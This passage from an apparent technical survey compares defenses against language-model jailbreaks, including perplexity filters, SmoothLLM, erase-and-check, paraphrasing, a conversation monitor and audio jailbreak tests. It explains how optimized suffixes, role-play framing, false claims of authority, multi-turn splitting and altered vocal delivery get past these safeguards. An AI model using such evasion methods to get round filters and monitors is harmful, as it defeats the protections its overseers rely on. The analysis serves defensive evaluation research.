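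An attacker who knows about the filter can search for a suffix that is both effective and probable. Jain and colleagues tested this in 2023. As they gave more weight to low perplexity, the attack's success rate fell below that of harmful requests with no suffix. They warned that better search methods could change this, and other attacks already produced fluent text.

Later evidence still supports using perplexity filters against gibberish. In Google's tests for *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable tokens, but poorly against a readable one. *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (2026) found that strings of junk tokens had clearly higher perplexity than natural text of similar length on every model tested. The filter needs only one pass through a small model, and Google's paper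 suggests that it may need no extra computation, since the assistant already calculates the necessary token probabilities.

### Changing characters and taking a vote

An optimized suffix depends on an exact sequence of tokens, so small changes tend to break it. The mildest change keeps every character and only splits the text into tokens differently. Jain and colleagues did this by randomly skipping 40% of the tokenizer's merges. GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna, an open chat model from 2023, and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, a similar model. On a third model, Falcon, it rose from 70% to 78%.

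Zheng and colleagues found that this kind of splitting usually leaves the text understandable, but it can also weaken refusals. When Jain and colleagues split harmful requests that contained no attack in the same way, Vicuna's rate of harmful answers rose from 6% to 11%.

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, changed the characters themselves and added a vote. Their defense has four steps:

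1. Make N copies of the message and randomly change q% of the characters in each. The changes can fall anywhere, since the defense doesn't know whether there is a suffix or where it starts.
2. Have the assistant answer every copy.
3. Have a judge label each answer as a successful jailbreak or not.
4. Take a majority vote, and return a random answer from the winning side.

If the reader's question about the novel's ending comes with an optimized suffix, adding a few typos will usually damage the suffix but leave the question readable. The assistant then receives something close to the plain question and can refuse it. This defense works only if the model would refuse the plain question and the suffix is more easily damaged than the question.

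Let α be the probability that one altered copy does not produce a jailbreak. A harmful answer needs more than half the votes to win, so a tie counts as a success for the defense. The probability that the defense succeeds is

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N.

Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N, and ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. With ten copies, the defense succeeds if at least five are safe. This happens 99.4% of the time if α is 0.8, but only 0.2% of the time if α is 0.1, compared with 10% for a single copy. Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so extra copies help only when random changes already stop the attack more often than not.

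The value of α depends on how many of the suffix's characters can change before the attack fails. Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if the attack still works when fewer than k of the suffix's characters have changed, but always fails when k or more have. In their tests on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the characters means 16 changes, about nine of them in the suffix, so nearly every copy would be safe if k is five.

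But suffixes don't break at a sharp threshold. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured the success rate of attacks on Llama 2 and Vicuna as more characters changed, and found a gradual decline that did not reach zero. In one of their fitted curves for Llama 2, about 10% of attacks still work after ten changes. They replaced the original assumption with a softer one, in which an attack has at most a probability ε of surviving k or more changes. This gives

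α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least k changes land in the suffix).

Setting ε to zero restores the original assumption. In their example, a defender wants to stop at least 95% of GCG attacks on Llama 2 and accepts an ε of 5%. They measured k to be six and conclude that ten copies are typically enough. This guarantee is more realistic, but it depends on the accuracy of the measurements, and a stronger attack or a different model would need new ones.

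Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, derived a condition for any defense that votes in this way. To keep the chance of failure below δ, it is enough that

α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2N).

For ten copies and a 5% chance of failure, the bound from Lin and colleagues requires an α of at least 0.89. The exact binomial formula gives the same protection with an α of about 0.70, so the simpler bound is quite conservative when there are few copies, although Lin and colleagues call it tight.

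In the original experiments, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests on undefended Vicuna and 51% on undefended Llama 2. With random replacements and more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%. Even two copies at a 10% replacement rate cut the success rate to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2, because one safe answer is enough for a tie.

The assistant has to generate N answers instead of one, and the typos also worsen its answers to harmless requests. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, using 20 copies with 5% of characters changed reduced Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%, and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. Changing more characters does more damage and can also distort the measured attack success rate, because a model may reply to badly garbled text that the question makes no sense, and some judges count that reply as a jailbreak.

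### Erasing tokens to expose the request

Erase-and-check, introduced in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), removes the suffix instead of damaging it. It uses a safety filter that labels text as harmful or harmless. The filter checks the full message, then the message without its last token, then without its last two, and so on, up to d tokens removed. If the filter labels any version harmful, the defense rejects the message.

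Let P be a harmful request and s any suffix of at most d tokens, and count "harmful" as 1 and "harmless" as 0. The theorem says that, on average over any collection of harmful requests,

E[erase-and-check(P + s)] ≥ E[filter(P)].

Suppose s has 20 tokens and d is at least 20. When the defense erases all 20 tokens of s, only P remains. If the filter labels P harmful, erase-and-check rejects the message, even if the suffix fools the filter on every other version. If d is only 19, the defense never checks P by itself, and the guarantee no longer applies.

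The defender can therefore calculate the guarantee without running any attacks, by measuring how often the filter catches plain harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues found that Llama 2, instructed to act as a filter, caught 92% of them. DistilBERT, a much smaller model they trained for the task, caught all 120 in its test set. The guarantee can't exceed the filter's detection rate on plain requests, so the theorem didn't cover the 8% that Llama 2 missed.

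The defense doesn't guarantee that harmless messages will be accepted, and erasing tokens can make them look harmful. Suppose the publisher's assistant is allowed to discuss the first chapter, and a reader writes, "Tell me the ending of chapter one." Erasing the last few tokens leaves "Tell me the ending," which the filter should reject. Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by training DistilBERT on shortened versions of harmless prompts. When the defense could erase up to 20 tokens, it accepted 98% of harmless prompts with DistilBERT and 97% with Llama 2.

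The number of checks depends on where the attacker might put the extra tokens. For a suffix of up to d tokens, the filter needs at most d + 1 checks. If a single block of up to d tokens could be anywhere in a message of n tokens, the number of checks grows roughly as n × d. If the extra tokens could be scattered, the filter has to try every combination. A 30-token message with up to six tokens removed has about 768,000 versions, compared with seven for a suffix of up to six tokens. In the scattered case, DistilBERT took an average of 0.32 seconds per harmless prompt when the limit was two tokens, and 28 seconds when it was six.

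Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only a random sample of the versions. Checking 30% of them caught more than 90% of GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens, in under 0.03 seconds per prompt. But the sample may leave out the one version that contains only the request, so the theorem no longer holds.

### Rewriting the message

A person who had to put a message with an optimized suffix into their own words would probably keep the request and drop the gibberish. Paraphrasing relies on a language model doing the same. Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite each message before it reached the target model:

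| Target model | GCG attack | GCG attack after paraphrasing | Harmful request with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

The percentages are rates of harmful answers. Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco, but the defense still depends on the model refusing the plain request. Alpaca rarely refused such requests, so paraphrasing could help little. The small improvement on Alpaca came from GPT-3.5, which sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful message and passed on its refusal instead.

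Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to harmless instructions, by about 10% on Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% on Guanaco. The paraphraser occasionally answered the instruction instead of rephrasing it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. Attackers can also target the paraphraser. With full access to it, Jain and colleagues found an input that made it reproduce an adversarial string exactly.

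In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) combined rewriting with a vote. Semantic smoothing makes several copies of a message and rewrites each in one of seven ways: correcting the spelling, putting verbs in the past tense, replacing words with synonyms, translating, summarizing, paraphrasing, or changing the layout. The assistant answers every rewritten copy and refuses the message if most of those answers are refusals.

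Some of these rewrites work better than others against a suffix attack. Correcting the spelling changes much of a gibberish string, while changing the tense may leave most of it intact because it contains few recognizable verbs. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose rewrites for each message, rewarding it when the language model refused attacks and answered harmless prompts correctly. They claimed the best balance of safety and usefulness among the defenses they compared. But changing the tense or translating a prompt can itself be an attack, so a rewrite could in principle make the model less likely to refuse even as it removes a suffix.

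Self-denoised smoothing randomly masks some of the tokens in each copy of a message, asks the model it protects to fill the gaps with fluent text, and takes a vote over the results. It relies on the model choosing ordinary words that keep the meaning of the request but not the exact string of the attack. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024) tested noise levels from 5% to 30% on Vicuna and claimed better protection than the other smoothing defenses against every attack it tried. In a separate test on sorting news articles by topic, the method improved accuracy under attack by 19.7% and reduced normal accuracy by 1.2%. Its mathematical guarantee applies only to classification tasks like this one, as *Breaking the Assumptions* explains, and the evidence on jailbreaks is only experimental.

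Rewriting adds model calls to those the vote already needs. Ten copies need ten rewrites and ten answers, plus a judge to label the answers. According to *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025), most smoothing defenses against jailbreaks use a second model for judging or paraphrasing, and that model adds considerable computation and may itself need a defense.

### A later comparison on optimized suffixes

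In 2026, Lin and colleagues tested most of these methods and a new one of their own, disrupt-and-rectify smoothing, on the same GCG attacks. The new method randomly changes characters or words in each copy of the request, which is meant to break the attack. It then repairs each copy with one of the seven rewrites from semantic smoothing so that the request is readable again.

The first three columns of numbers show the attack success rate. The last shows how often Qwen2.5 followed harmless instructions, such as writing a letter entirely in lower case. For both smoothing methods that rewrite the text, the results are for the version that learns which rewrite to use.

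| Defense | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 | Harmless instructions, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 49.4% | 19.4% | 61.6% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 61.0% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 0% | 10.3% | 34.4% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 0.8% | 12.0% | 31.3% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2.2% | 0% | 2.4% | 56.2% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 58.0% |

The perplexity filter stopped every GCG attack and had almost no effect on harmless instructions, although it is the simplest method in the table and uses the least compute. This result is fairly convincing because Lin and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own method, which uses more compute, was better. But their harmless instructions were in ordinary English, so a service that receives a lot of code or very short messages would probably have more false alarms.

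SmoothLLM did much worse on Qwen2.5 than its original results would suggest. It cut the attack success rate only from 19.4% to 12.0%, and nearly halved performance on harmless instructions. Erase-and-check reduced that performance by a similar amount. Since it doesn't alter the messages it accepts, it presumably rejected many harmless ones, far more than the 2% or 3% that Kumar and colleagues reported on their own, simpler prompts. Attacks on Qwen2.5 still succeeded 10.3% of the time with erase-and-check. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover requests that the filter misses or suffixes longer than the limit.

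These models are all small or old by 2026 standards, and the GCG prompts were fixed attacks that Lin and colleagues had generated against undefended models. Robey and colleagues adapted GCG to SmoothLLM and found the adapted attack no more effective, but they had to run the search on an approximation of the defense. Nasr and colleagues broke many published defenses with adaptive attacks, so the low rates in the table are best read as evidence of protection against suffixes already in circulation.

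Services that do want to vote across copies of a message may need only two against this kind of attack. On Llama 2, disrupt-and-rectify smoothing with two copies took 1.6 seconds per message and let through at most 1.0% of GCG attacks. Ten copies took 7.7 seconds and let through at most 0.8%. A single copy took 0.7 seconds.

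## What happens to preprocessing when the attack lies in the meaning?

The reader who wants the novel's ending might write in plain English that she edits the book and needs its last chapter summarized for the back cover. Canonicalization would have no odd characters to normalize, and a perplexity filter would not flag such ordinary text. Adding a few typos to the prompt or paraphrasing it faithfully would leave the false claim in place.

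In *Breaking the Assumptions* (August 2026), Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested whether preprocessing fails against such attacks in practice. They audited six published defenses, five for single messages and one for whole conversations. They call a jailbreak semantic if the prompt is fluent natural language, with a perplexity in the range of ordinary text, and contains no compact run of tokens whose removal would neutralize it. They argue that no such run exists when the attack lies in the meaning of the whole prompt. Most such attacks are pragmatic in the scheme of Rao and colleagues.

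### Six defenses and 100 public prompts

For each defense, Pratap and colleagues wrote down the condition it relies on, asked whether a fluent attack could meet that condition, and predicted what the data would look like if it could not. They say they fixed the predictions before inspecting any results. Some were easy to satisfy. For example, almost any result would fit their prediction that self-denoised smoothing would produce outcomes that "track the model", with a vote that amplifies noise. They made a much more specific prediction for erase-and-check, that the attack success rate would not change at all as the defense erased more text.

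The researchers collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and added some of their own. They tested six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters on a local workstation. Llama Guard 3, a guard model, labeled the answers, and three people checked a subset of the labels. All the attacks were static, and the audit did not measure how often the single-message defenses refuse harmless requests.

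The paper counts 13,800 evaluation records, which overstates the amount of independent evidence. The conversation test accounts for 6,000 of them. Another 3,000 come from running the perplexity filter at five thresholds, and 1,800 come from running erase-and-check at three depths. The single-message results all use the same small collection of prompts.

| Defense | Mean of six models | Granite 4.1 | Phi-4 | Highest of the other four |
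|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 56% | 24% | 0% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2% | 49% | 38% | 4% |
| Erase-and-check | 13.2% | 43% | 20% | 11% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 10.7% | 28% | 36% | 0% |
| Semantic smoothing | 16.0% | 62.5% | 32% | 1.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 11.5% | 52% | 11% | 5% |

The table shows attack success rates for single messages. Without any defense, Gemma 4, DeepSeek-R1, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 refused all 100 prompts. A defense can't lower a success rate of zero, so on these four models it could only look useless or harmful. Any evidence of a benefit must come from IBM's Granite 4.1 and Microsoft's Phi-4, which accounted for all 80 attacks that succeeded without a defense.

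Pratap and colleagues conclude that for single messages, the choice of model matters more than the choice of defense. That is a fair reading of the table, at least for public prompts. Developers may well have trained their models on some of these prompts or similar ones, so the four perfect scores are weak evidence of how the models would handle a new story.

### Attacks that no erasure removes

SmoothLLM and erase-and-check both assume the attack occupies a limited part of the message. Pratap and colleagues call the failure of this assumption a locality violation.

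Erase-and-check removed up to 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt, counting from the end, with the 50% limit averaging 198 tokens. The attack success rate was 13.16% at all three depths. For every prompt, the erased versions were either all safe or all unsafe. The paper takes this to mean that the attack can't be localized to any part of the prompt.

The test doesn't quite show that, because it erased text only from the end of the message. If the reader first claims to be the editor and then asks for the last chapter, erasing from the end removes the question and keeps the claim. Erasing from the beginning would leave the plain question, which a filter might well catch. Kumar and colleagues also designed a version of erase-and-check that looks for a block of extra tokens anywhere in the message, but it needs a lot of computation when the block is as long as a typical role-play introduction.

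The flat rate corresponds to 79 successes in 600 conversations at each depth. Fresh answers from a language model would normally vary by at least a few successes, so the team may have judged one set of answers and reused it. In that case, the flat rate shows only that the filter's decisions didn't change with depth.

Under the original rule, erase-and-check rejects a message as soon as the filter labels one version harmful. Yet in the audit, 91 of the 283 records in which every version was unsafe were missed jailbreaks. The paper does not explain how those messages got through, or whether "unsafe" there describes the filter's label or the model's answer.

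The theorem behind the defense covers only short suffixes, so none of this contradicts it. A fluent jailbreak has no added suffix, so the guarantee covers only what the filter can detect by itself. If the filter doesn't detect a harmful request inside a story, erasing words from the end is unlikely to help.

With SmoothLLM, the mean attack success rate was slightly higher than with no defense. On Phi-4 it rose from 24% to 38%, the largest increase among the single-message results. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random typos left the story intact but disturbed the wording that Phi-4 had learned to refuse. Jain and colleagues saw a similar effect when they split plain harmful requests into unusual tokens. If Pratap and colleagues are right, more typos would raise the rate further, but they didn't test this.

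The vote could also have contributed. If a model gives harmful answers to 70% of the altered copies of a prompt, a majority vote over ten copies lets the attack through about 85% of the time. Changing a few characters in a story is unlikely to lower that 70% much.

### Rewriting that preserves the attack

Semantic smoothing works well against an optimized suffix, because the suffix is gibberish and has no meaning for a rewrite to preserve. On the audit's prompts, 16.0% of conversations (192 of 1,200) ended in a jailbreak with semantic smoothing, compared with 13.3% without a defense. The rate rose on both Granite and Phi-4. Pratap and colleagues argue that a rewrite can't both preserve the meaning and disrupt the attack when the attack lies in the meaning. They add that a paraphrase may sometimes help the attacker by introducing wording that safety training didn't cover.

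Their argument is strongest when the rewrite keeps everything in the message. But a rewrite can keep a request and drop the reason given for granting it. "She says she is the editor and wants a summary of the last chapter" preserves the attack, while "Summarize the last chapter" keeps the request but removes the false claim the attack depends on. Summarizing is one of semantic smoothing's seven rewrites, but the audit doesn't give separate results for each, so it's unclear whether some dropped the framing more often than others.

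Self-denoised smoothing gave the clearest benefit in the audit. The team used seven copies of each prompt and masked 30% of the tokens, which cut the attack success rate on Granite from 56% to 28% (p < 0.001). Pratap and colleagues had expected the model to rebuild the attack as it filled the gaps, since the visible 70% of a role-play prompt largely determines the rest. They suggest that masking sometimes removed enough of the role-play to restore Granite's refusals.

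On Phi-4 the same defense raised the rate from 24% to 36%, although the change was not statistically significant. Another 43 of the 600 runs ended in errors, and the paper excludes them from the rates and does not report which models they came from. The Granite result is still evidence that partly destroying a fluent prompt can help, but nobody yet knows on which models.

### Attacks that look like ordinary text

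In 3,000 records, the perplexity score never crossed the alarm threshold, and 346 successful jailbreaks passed. This confirms a known limit, since Alon and Kamfonas had already reported that their detector missed human-written attacks. Pratap and colleagues say that the attacks scored below the average for harmless text. If so, lowering the threshold would reject a large share of harmless messages before it caught the attacks.

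Two other studies support the main finding. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) ran a perplexity filter on 1,000 human-written jailbreaks collected from the internet, and all passed. On the Vicuna model, the same filter let through only 4% of suffix attacks made with GCG. *Before the Script, Set the Stage* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested fluent prompts spread over several turns on a newer model, GLM-4.7. The prompts had perplexities between 17 and 80, far below the filter's threshold of 175, so the filter blocked none.

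### A monitor for whole conversations

A conversation monitor also looks for unusual scores, but it can combine weak evidence from several turns. Pratap and colleagues tested one on attacks that split a harmful goal across four turns, using 1,000 conversations per model.

After each turn i, a scorer compares how likely its output would be in an attack and in a harmless conversation. The logarithm of that ratio, ℓᵢ, is positive if an attack is the likelier explanation. The monitor keeps a running total,

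Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ), starting from G₀ = 0,

and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. Suppose h is 2 and the four scores are −0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. The total goes from 0 to 0.8, 1.7 and 2.4, so the alarm comes at the fourth turn, although no single message was suspicious enough to trigger it.

Statisticians call this a CUSUM rule, for "cumulative sum". For a given rate of false alarms, it provably keeps the worst-case delay before detection close to the minimum. But the proof requires scores that are negative on average in harmless conversations and positive on average once an attack begins. A reader who asks which suspects remain in chapter ten, and then who has an alibi in chapter eleven, may produce scores near zero throughout, so that the total never builds up.

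Of the 6,000 conversations, 2,526 (42.1%) ended in a jailbreak. The monitor raised an alarm in 306 of these (12.1%). It also raised 523 alarms in the other 3,474 conversations (15.1%), which the paper reports as false alarms on clean conversations. On these figures, alarms were slightly more common in conversations without a jailbreak.

The figure of 15.1% is hard to interpret. The paper describes no harmless conversations in this test, so the "clean" ones appear to be attacks that failed, and an alarm during a failed attack is not a mistake in the usual sense. The paper also doesn't specify whether an alarm stopped the conversation. If it did, an attack that the monitor halted in time would count as a false alarm and be left out of the 12.1%. There was also no run without the monitor, so we can't tell whether it lowered the success rate, which was 42.1%.

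The auditors chose to use a running total. The published monitor inspects the whole conversation after each turn and decides whether to halt, but its designers didn't specify how to accumulate evidence. They had reported a 93% success rate for the defense on their own benchmark, but Pratap and colleagues think the individual steps in that benchmark were more suspicious. Half of the audit's records used a keyword scorer and half used a language model, and the paper gives only the combined result. If the keyword scorer caught nothing and the successful attacks were evenly divided between the scorers, the language model still caught only about a quarter of them.

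DeepSeek-R1 refused every single-message prompt, but 75.7% of the multi-turn attacks on it succeeded. The rates for Qwen and Gemma also rose from zero, to 34.9% and 21.0%. OLMo did best, at 5.0%. A perfect score on public single-message jailbreaks was therefore a poor predictor of how a model would handle a request split into harmless-looking steps.

### How large is the noise?

In their audit, Pratap and colleagues attribute the 14-point rise on Phi-4 to SmoothLLM and report a p-value of about 0.03. The rise was the largest in 30 comparisons between a defense and an undefended model, and they did not correct for multiple comparisons. The perplexity filter provides a check on such differences. On the same model, the attack success rate fell from 24% to 11% with this filter, even though its perplexity score never triggered an alarm. Applying the audit's own test to 24 and 11 successes in 100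 gives a p-value of about 0.02, so this fall looks at least as significant as the rise under SmoothLLM.

A "token-ratio heuristic" might explain the fall. The paper reports that it filtered another 803 records, about 27% of the total, without any score above the threshold, but never defines "filtered". If the heuristic blocked those messages, the defense did stop some attacks, and the statement that it detected nothing applies only to the perplexity score. But blocking 27% of the prompts evenly would have cut Phi-4's rate to about 18% and Granite's from 56% to 41%, whereas the reported rates were 11% and 52%. If "filtered" instead means that the messages passed through, the defense did nothing and the 13-point fall is noise.

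Increases are easier to interpret under defenses that only block messages. A perplexity filter and erase-and-check, as originally designed, either reject a message or pass it on unchanged, so neither can make a model more willing to answer. Yet Gemma's rate rose from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 0% to 11% with erase-and-check. The paper lists 11 cases in which a defense made a model less safe, and five involve these two.

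Random variation in the answers is probably not the whole explanation. If DeepSeek-R1's true rate of harmful answers to these attacks were 11%, the chance of seeing none in 100 undefended attempts would be below one in 50,000. A setting, the judge's behavior, or something else presumably differed between the runs. Differences of around ten points in the table are therefore weak evidence that a defense helped or harmed. The 28-point fall on Granite is well outside that range, but the rise on Phi-4 under SmoothLLM is close to it.

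*Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails* has the same problem. An automated attack that writes fluent prompts succeeded 53% of the time against undefended Vicuna, 84% with SmoothLLM, and 83% with the perplexity filter, even though the filter let every prompt through. The attack generated new prompts for each defense, so differences between the prompts could explain most of the apparent harm from SmoothLLM.

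### Other tests on fluent attacks

*Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails* avoids that problem by testing every defense on the same fixed set of 1,000 human-written jailbreaks. SmoothLLM lowered their success rate from 47.4% to 40.2% on Vicuna but raised it from 7.8% to 11.5% on Llama 3. It had a much larger effect on GCG suffixes, cutting their success rate on Vicuna from 89% to 14%. These results agree with the audit, which used a tenth as many prompts and a different judge.

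SmoothLLM did better against some other fluent attacks on Vicuna. One of them breaks a request into innocent-looking pieces, and its success rate fell from 78% to 41%. On Llama 3, the success rate of the same type of attack rose from 10% to 15%. The typos may have prevented Vicuna, the weaker model, from putting the pieces back together. If so, the benefit could shrink as models get better at reading damaged text.

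The evidence on paraphrasing is mixed. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) reports that paraphrasing reduced successful attacks from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 but raised them from 50% to 60% on Mistral. The test used only 20 prompts, half role-play and half obfuscated text, so the rise on Mistral amounts to two prompts. The judge was a phrase-matching program that missed refusals written with curly apostrophes. In the paper's larger experiment, it wrongly counted at least 49 of Llama 3.1's refusals as successful attacks, so part of Llama 3.1's large improvement with paraphrasing may be an error.

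Chen and colleagues found that the attack success rate rose 6.8 points when they paraphrased their multi-turn prompts. The rise could easily be noise, because their undefended success rate on the same model was 70% in this test and 75% in their main experiment. The result is still evidence against any large benefit from paraphrasing.

Paraphrasing helped more in two studies that focus on attacks. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025), paraphrasing raised refusal rates on two OpenAI models from 1–3% to 22–30%. Without a persona, the models refused 85–99% of the same requests, so paraphrasing recovered only part of the lost protection. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) reported that paraphrasing cut the success rates of persuasive prompts from 92–94% to 34–60%, and that summarizing cut them further.

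These results count against the claim that rewriting can't work when the attack lies in the meaning. Summarizing probably did better because it is less faithful. A short summary has to leave something out, and the persuasion is less essential than the request. But summarizing can also remove context that matters from harmless messages. If the real editor asks for the last chapter, a summary that drops her role removes the assistant's reason to help. Zeng and colleagues likewise warn that defenses that generalize well can make a model less useful.

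A more targeted approach is to identify the request inside the framing before judging it. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) scores the parts of a prompt by how well they match the user's underlying intent, extracts the important ones and bases detection on them. This separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts better than scoring the parts at random, and detection improved as the extraction became more accurate. Unlike spelling correction or random masking, the method must identify which words carry the request, so its performance is limited by how well it interprets the message.

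## Does the same division hold for spoken attacks?

Speech is a useful test of whether attacks on form and attacks on meaning need different defenses, because a speaker can change how a request sounds without changing its words, whereas misspelling a written request changes the text. The reader who wants the novel's ending could ask for it aloud calmly, in a panic, with a strong accent or over a bad phone line, and a good transcript would be the same each time.

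Some voice assistants transcribe speech and pass only the text to a language model. In a large audio-language model, an encoder converts the recording into internal representations, and the language model generates an answer from them. Accent, emotion and noise can therefore affect whether the model refuses.

### Four layers of a spoken attack

Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, sort attacks by the point at which they intervene:

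- Semantic attacks change what the speaker says.
- Acoustic attacks change how the voice says it, for example its accent, emotion, age or speed.
- Signal attacks process the recording, for example by adding noise, shifting the pitch or compressing the file. Some attackers optimize the noise against a particular model.
- Embedding attacks target the model's internal representations of the sound.

Feng and colleagues' semantic layer is broader than Rao and colleagues' semantic level because it includes role-play and fiction, which are pragmatic. The other three layers mostly correspond to the signal level. The exception is a change of spoken language, which Feng and colleagues count as acoustic even though translation replaces the words.

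### Ten models, five attacks and two defenses

In May 2026, Feng and colleagues tested ten open audio models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They converted 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from the public collection JailbreakBench into synthetic speech and gave the models only the audio.

A language model rewrote each harmful request for the three semantic attacks. The literal attack adds orders, such as to ignore earlier instructions or never refuse. Narrative framing gives the assistant a role to play. Content dilution surrounds the request with unrelated harmless tasks.

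The acoustic and signal attacks used 20 recordings of each request, always including the unaltered one, and counted as successful if any recording worked. The semantic attacks had only one try per request, so their success rates are not directly comparable with those of the other two.

One defense was VoiceSHIELD-Small, a guard model that classifies a recording before the assistant receives it. The other was a system prompt that told the assistant to answer harmless requests normally, even on sensitive topics, and to refuse requests for practical help in causing harm. A language model labeled the answers, and its labels agreed well with human labels (kappa 0.86 for harmful answers and 0.81 for refusals).

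| Attack | Tries | No defense | Guard model | Defensive prompt | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| Literal | 1 | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| Narrative framing | 1 | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% | 21.2% |
| Content dilution | 1 | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% | 13.7% |
| Acoustic | 20 | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% | 33.2% |
| Signal | 20 | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% | 14.5% |
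| Mean of the six rows above | – | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% | 15.8% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1 | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% | 31.3% |

The guard's results look like good evidence for matching defenses to levels. The guard stopped nearly all the literal attacks, more than half of the narrative ones, and almost none of the acoustic ones. The defensive prompt's results support matching less well, since a plain-language instruction cut successful signal attacks by about 90%.

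### What the guard result shows

The guard's training could explain much of this pattern. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 2,000 malicious clips, including orders to ignore previous instructions and false claims to be an administrator. The literal attack uses similar language, so the guard may have recognized jailbreak phrases rather than harmful requests.

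The guard seems to have been poor at recognizing harmful requests without those phrases. The timing figures in the study by Feng and colleagues imply that it blocked about 40 of the 200 plain recordings. The rise in refusals suggests that roughly 15 of those were harmless, so it blocked about 25 of the 100 harmful ones. A guard that misses most plain harmful requests is a poor test of whether an accent or an echo would hide them.

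Another problem is that only 283 of the 2,000 acoustic recordings were in English, so this mostly tested the guard in languages other than English. Ranjan and colleagues trained it only on English and warn that it will not work reliably in others. The guard also did little against the signal recordings, which were all in English, but it may have missed the same requests that it missed in the plain recordings.

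A better test would start with a guard that catches the plain recording and then change only the sound. A guard that reads an accurate transcript should still catch the attack, because the same words produce the same transcript in any tone of voice.

### Tone of voice by itself

Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, varied the delivery of spoken requests while keeping the words and the synthetic voice the same. They gave Qwen2-Audio, an open model from 2024, one try per recording. The model gave harmful answers to 4 of 95 requests in a neutral tone, 38 in a panicked tone, 35 in an angry tone and 32 when the speech was fast.

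These differences are too large to come from repeated tries alone. They are also better evidence about delivery than the acoustic attack in the larger experiment, which combined changes in delivery with translation. But they come from one older model. GPT-4o did better, giving harmful answers to 15 of the 95 requests even when Qian and Li counted a success on any of six deliveries, one of them in a different voice.

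A panicked voice could work as a plea for help, which would make the attack pragmatic. But fast speech worked nearly as well without any obvious plea, so at least part of the effect probably comes from the unfamiliar sound. In both cases, reading the same words in a neutral voice would undo the attack, so the attack belongs at the signal level under the rule for choosing a level.

### Did the defensive prompt just make models refuse more?

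The prompt raised the models' refusal rate for harmless requests from 17.1% to 46.1%, so they refused about 35% of the harmless requests they had answered without it.

If the prompt had blocked harmful requests at the same rate, the success rate of acoustic attacks would have fallen from 45.8% to about 30%, and that of signal attacks from 22.3% to about 14%. The actual rates were 9.8% and 2.2%, so the prompt didn't cause refusals at random.

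It may still have only lowered the level of suspicion at which the models refuse. A more cautious model would refuse the most suspicious requests first, without getting any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Ruling this out would require comparing defenses at the same benign refusal rate, which Feng and colleagues did not do.

The results for individual models vary widely:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Acoustic attacks | Signal attacks |
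|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 6% → 53% | 55% → 1% | 62% → 1% |
| MiDashengLM 7B | 5% → 14% | 60% → 23% | 37% → 7% |
| MOSS-Audio 4B | 56% → 75% | 12% → 22% | 6% → 2% |

Each entry gives the rate without a defense and then with the prompt. The prompt protected Audio Flamingo almost perfectly, but the model then refused about half of all harmless requests. MiDashengLM also became much safer, with a much smaller increase in refusals of harmless requests. MOSS-Audio refused more harmless requests with the prompt, yet became more vulnerable to acoustic attacks.

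The harmless requests were all in English, in the same neutral voice and without added noise. A model that tended to refuse anything that sounded unusual would look very safe in this test, but it might also refuse many harmless requests from people with strong accents or bad microphones. Nobody measured these refusals, which would affect some users much more than others.

### Why an instruction can work against altered sound

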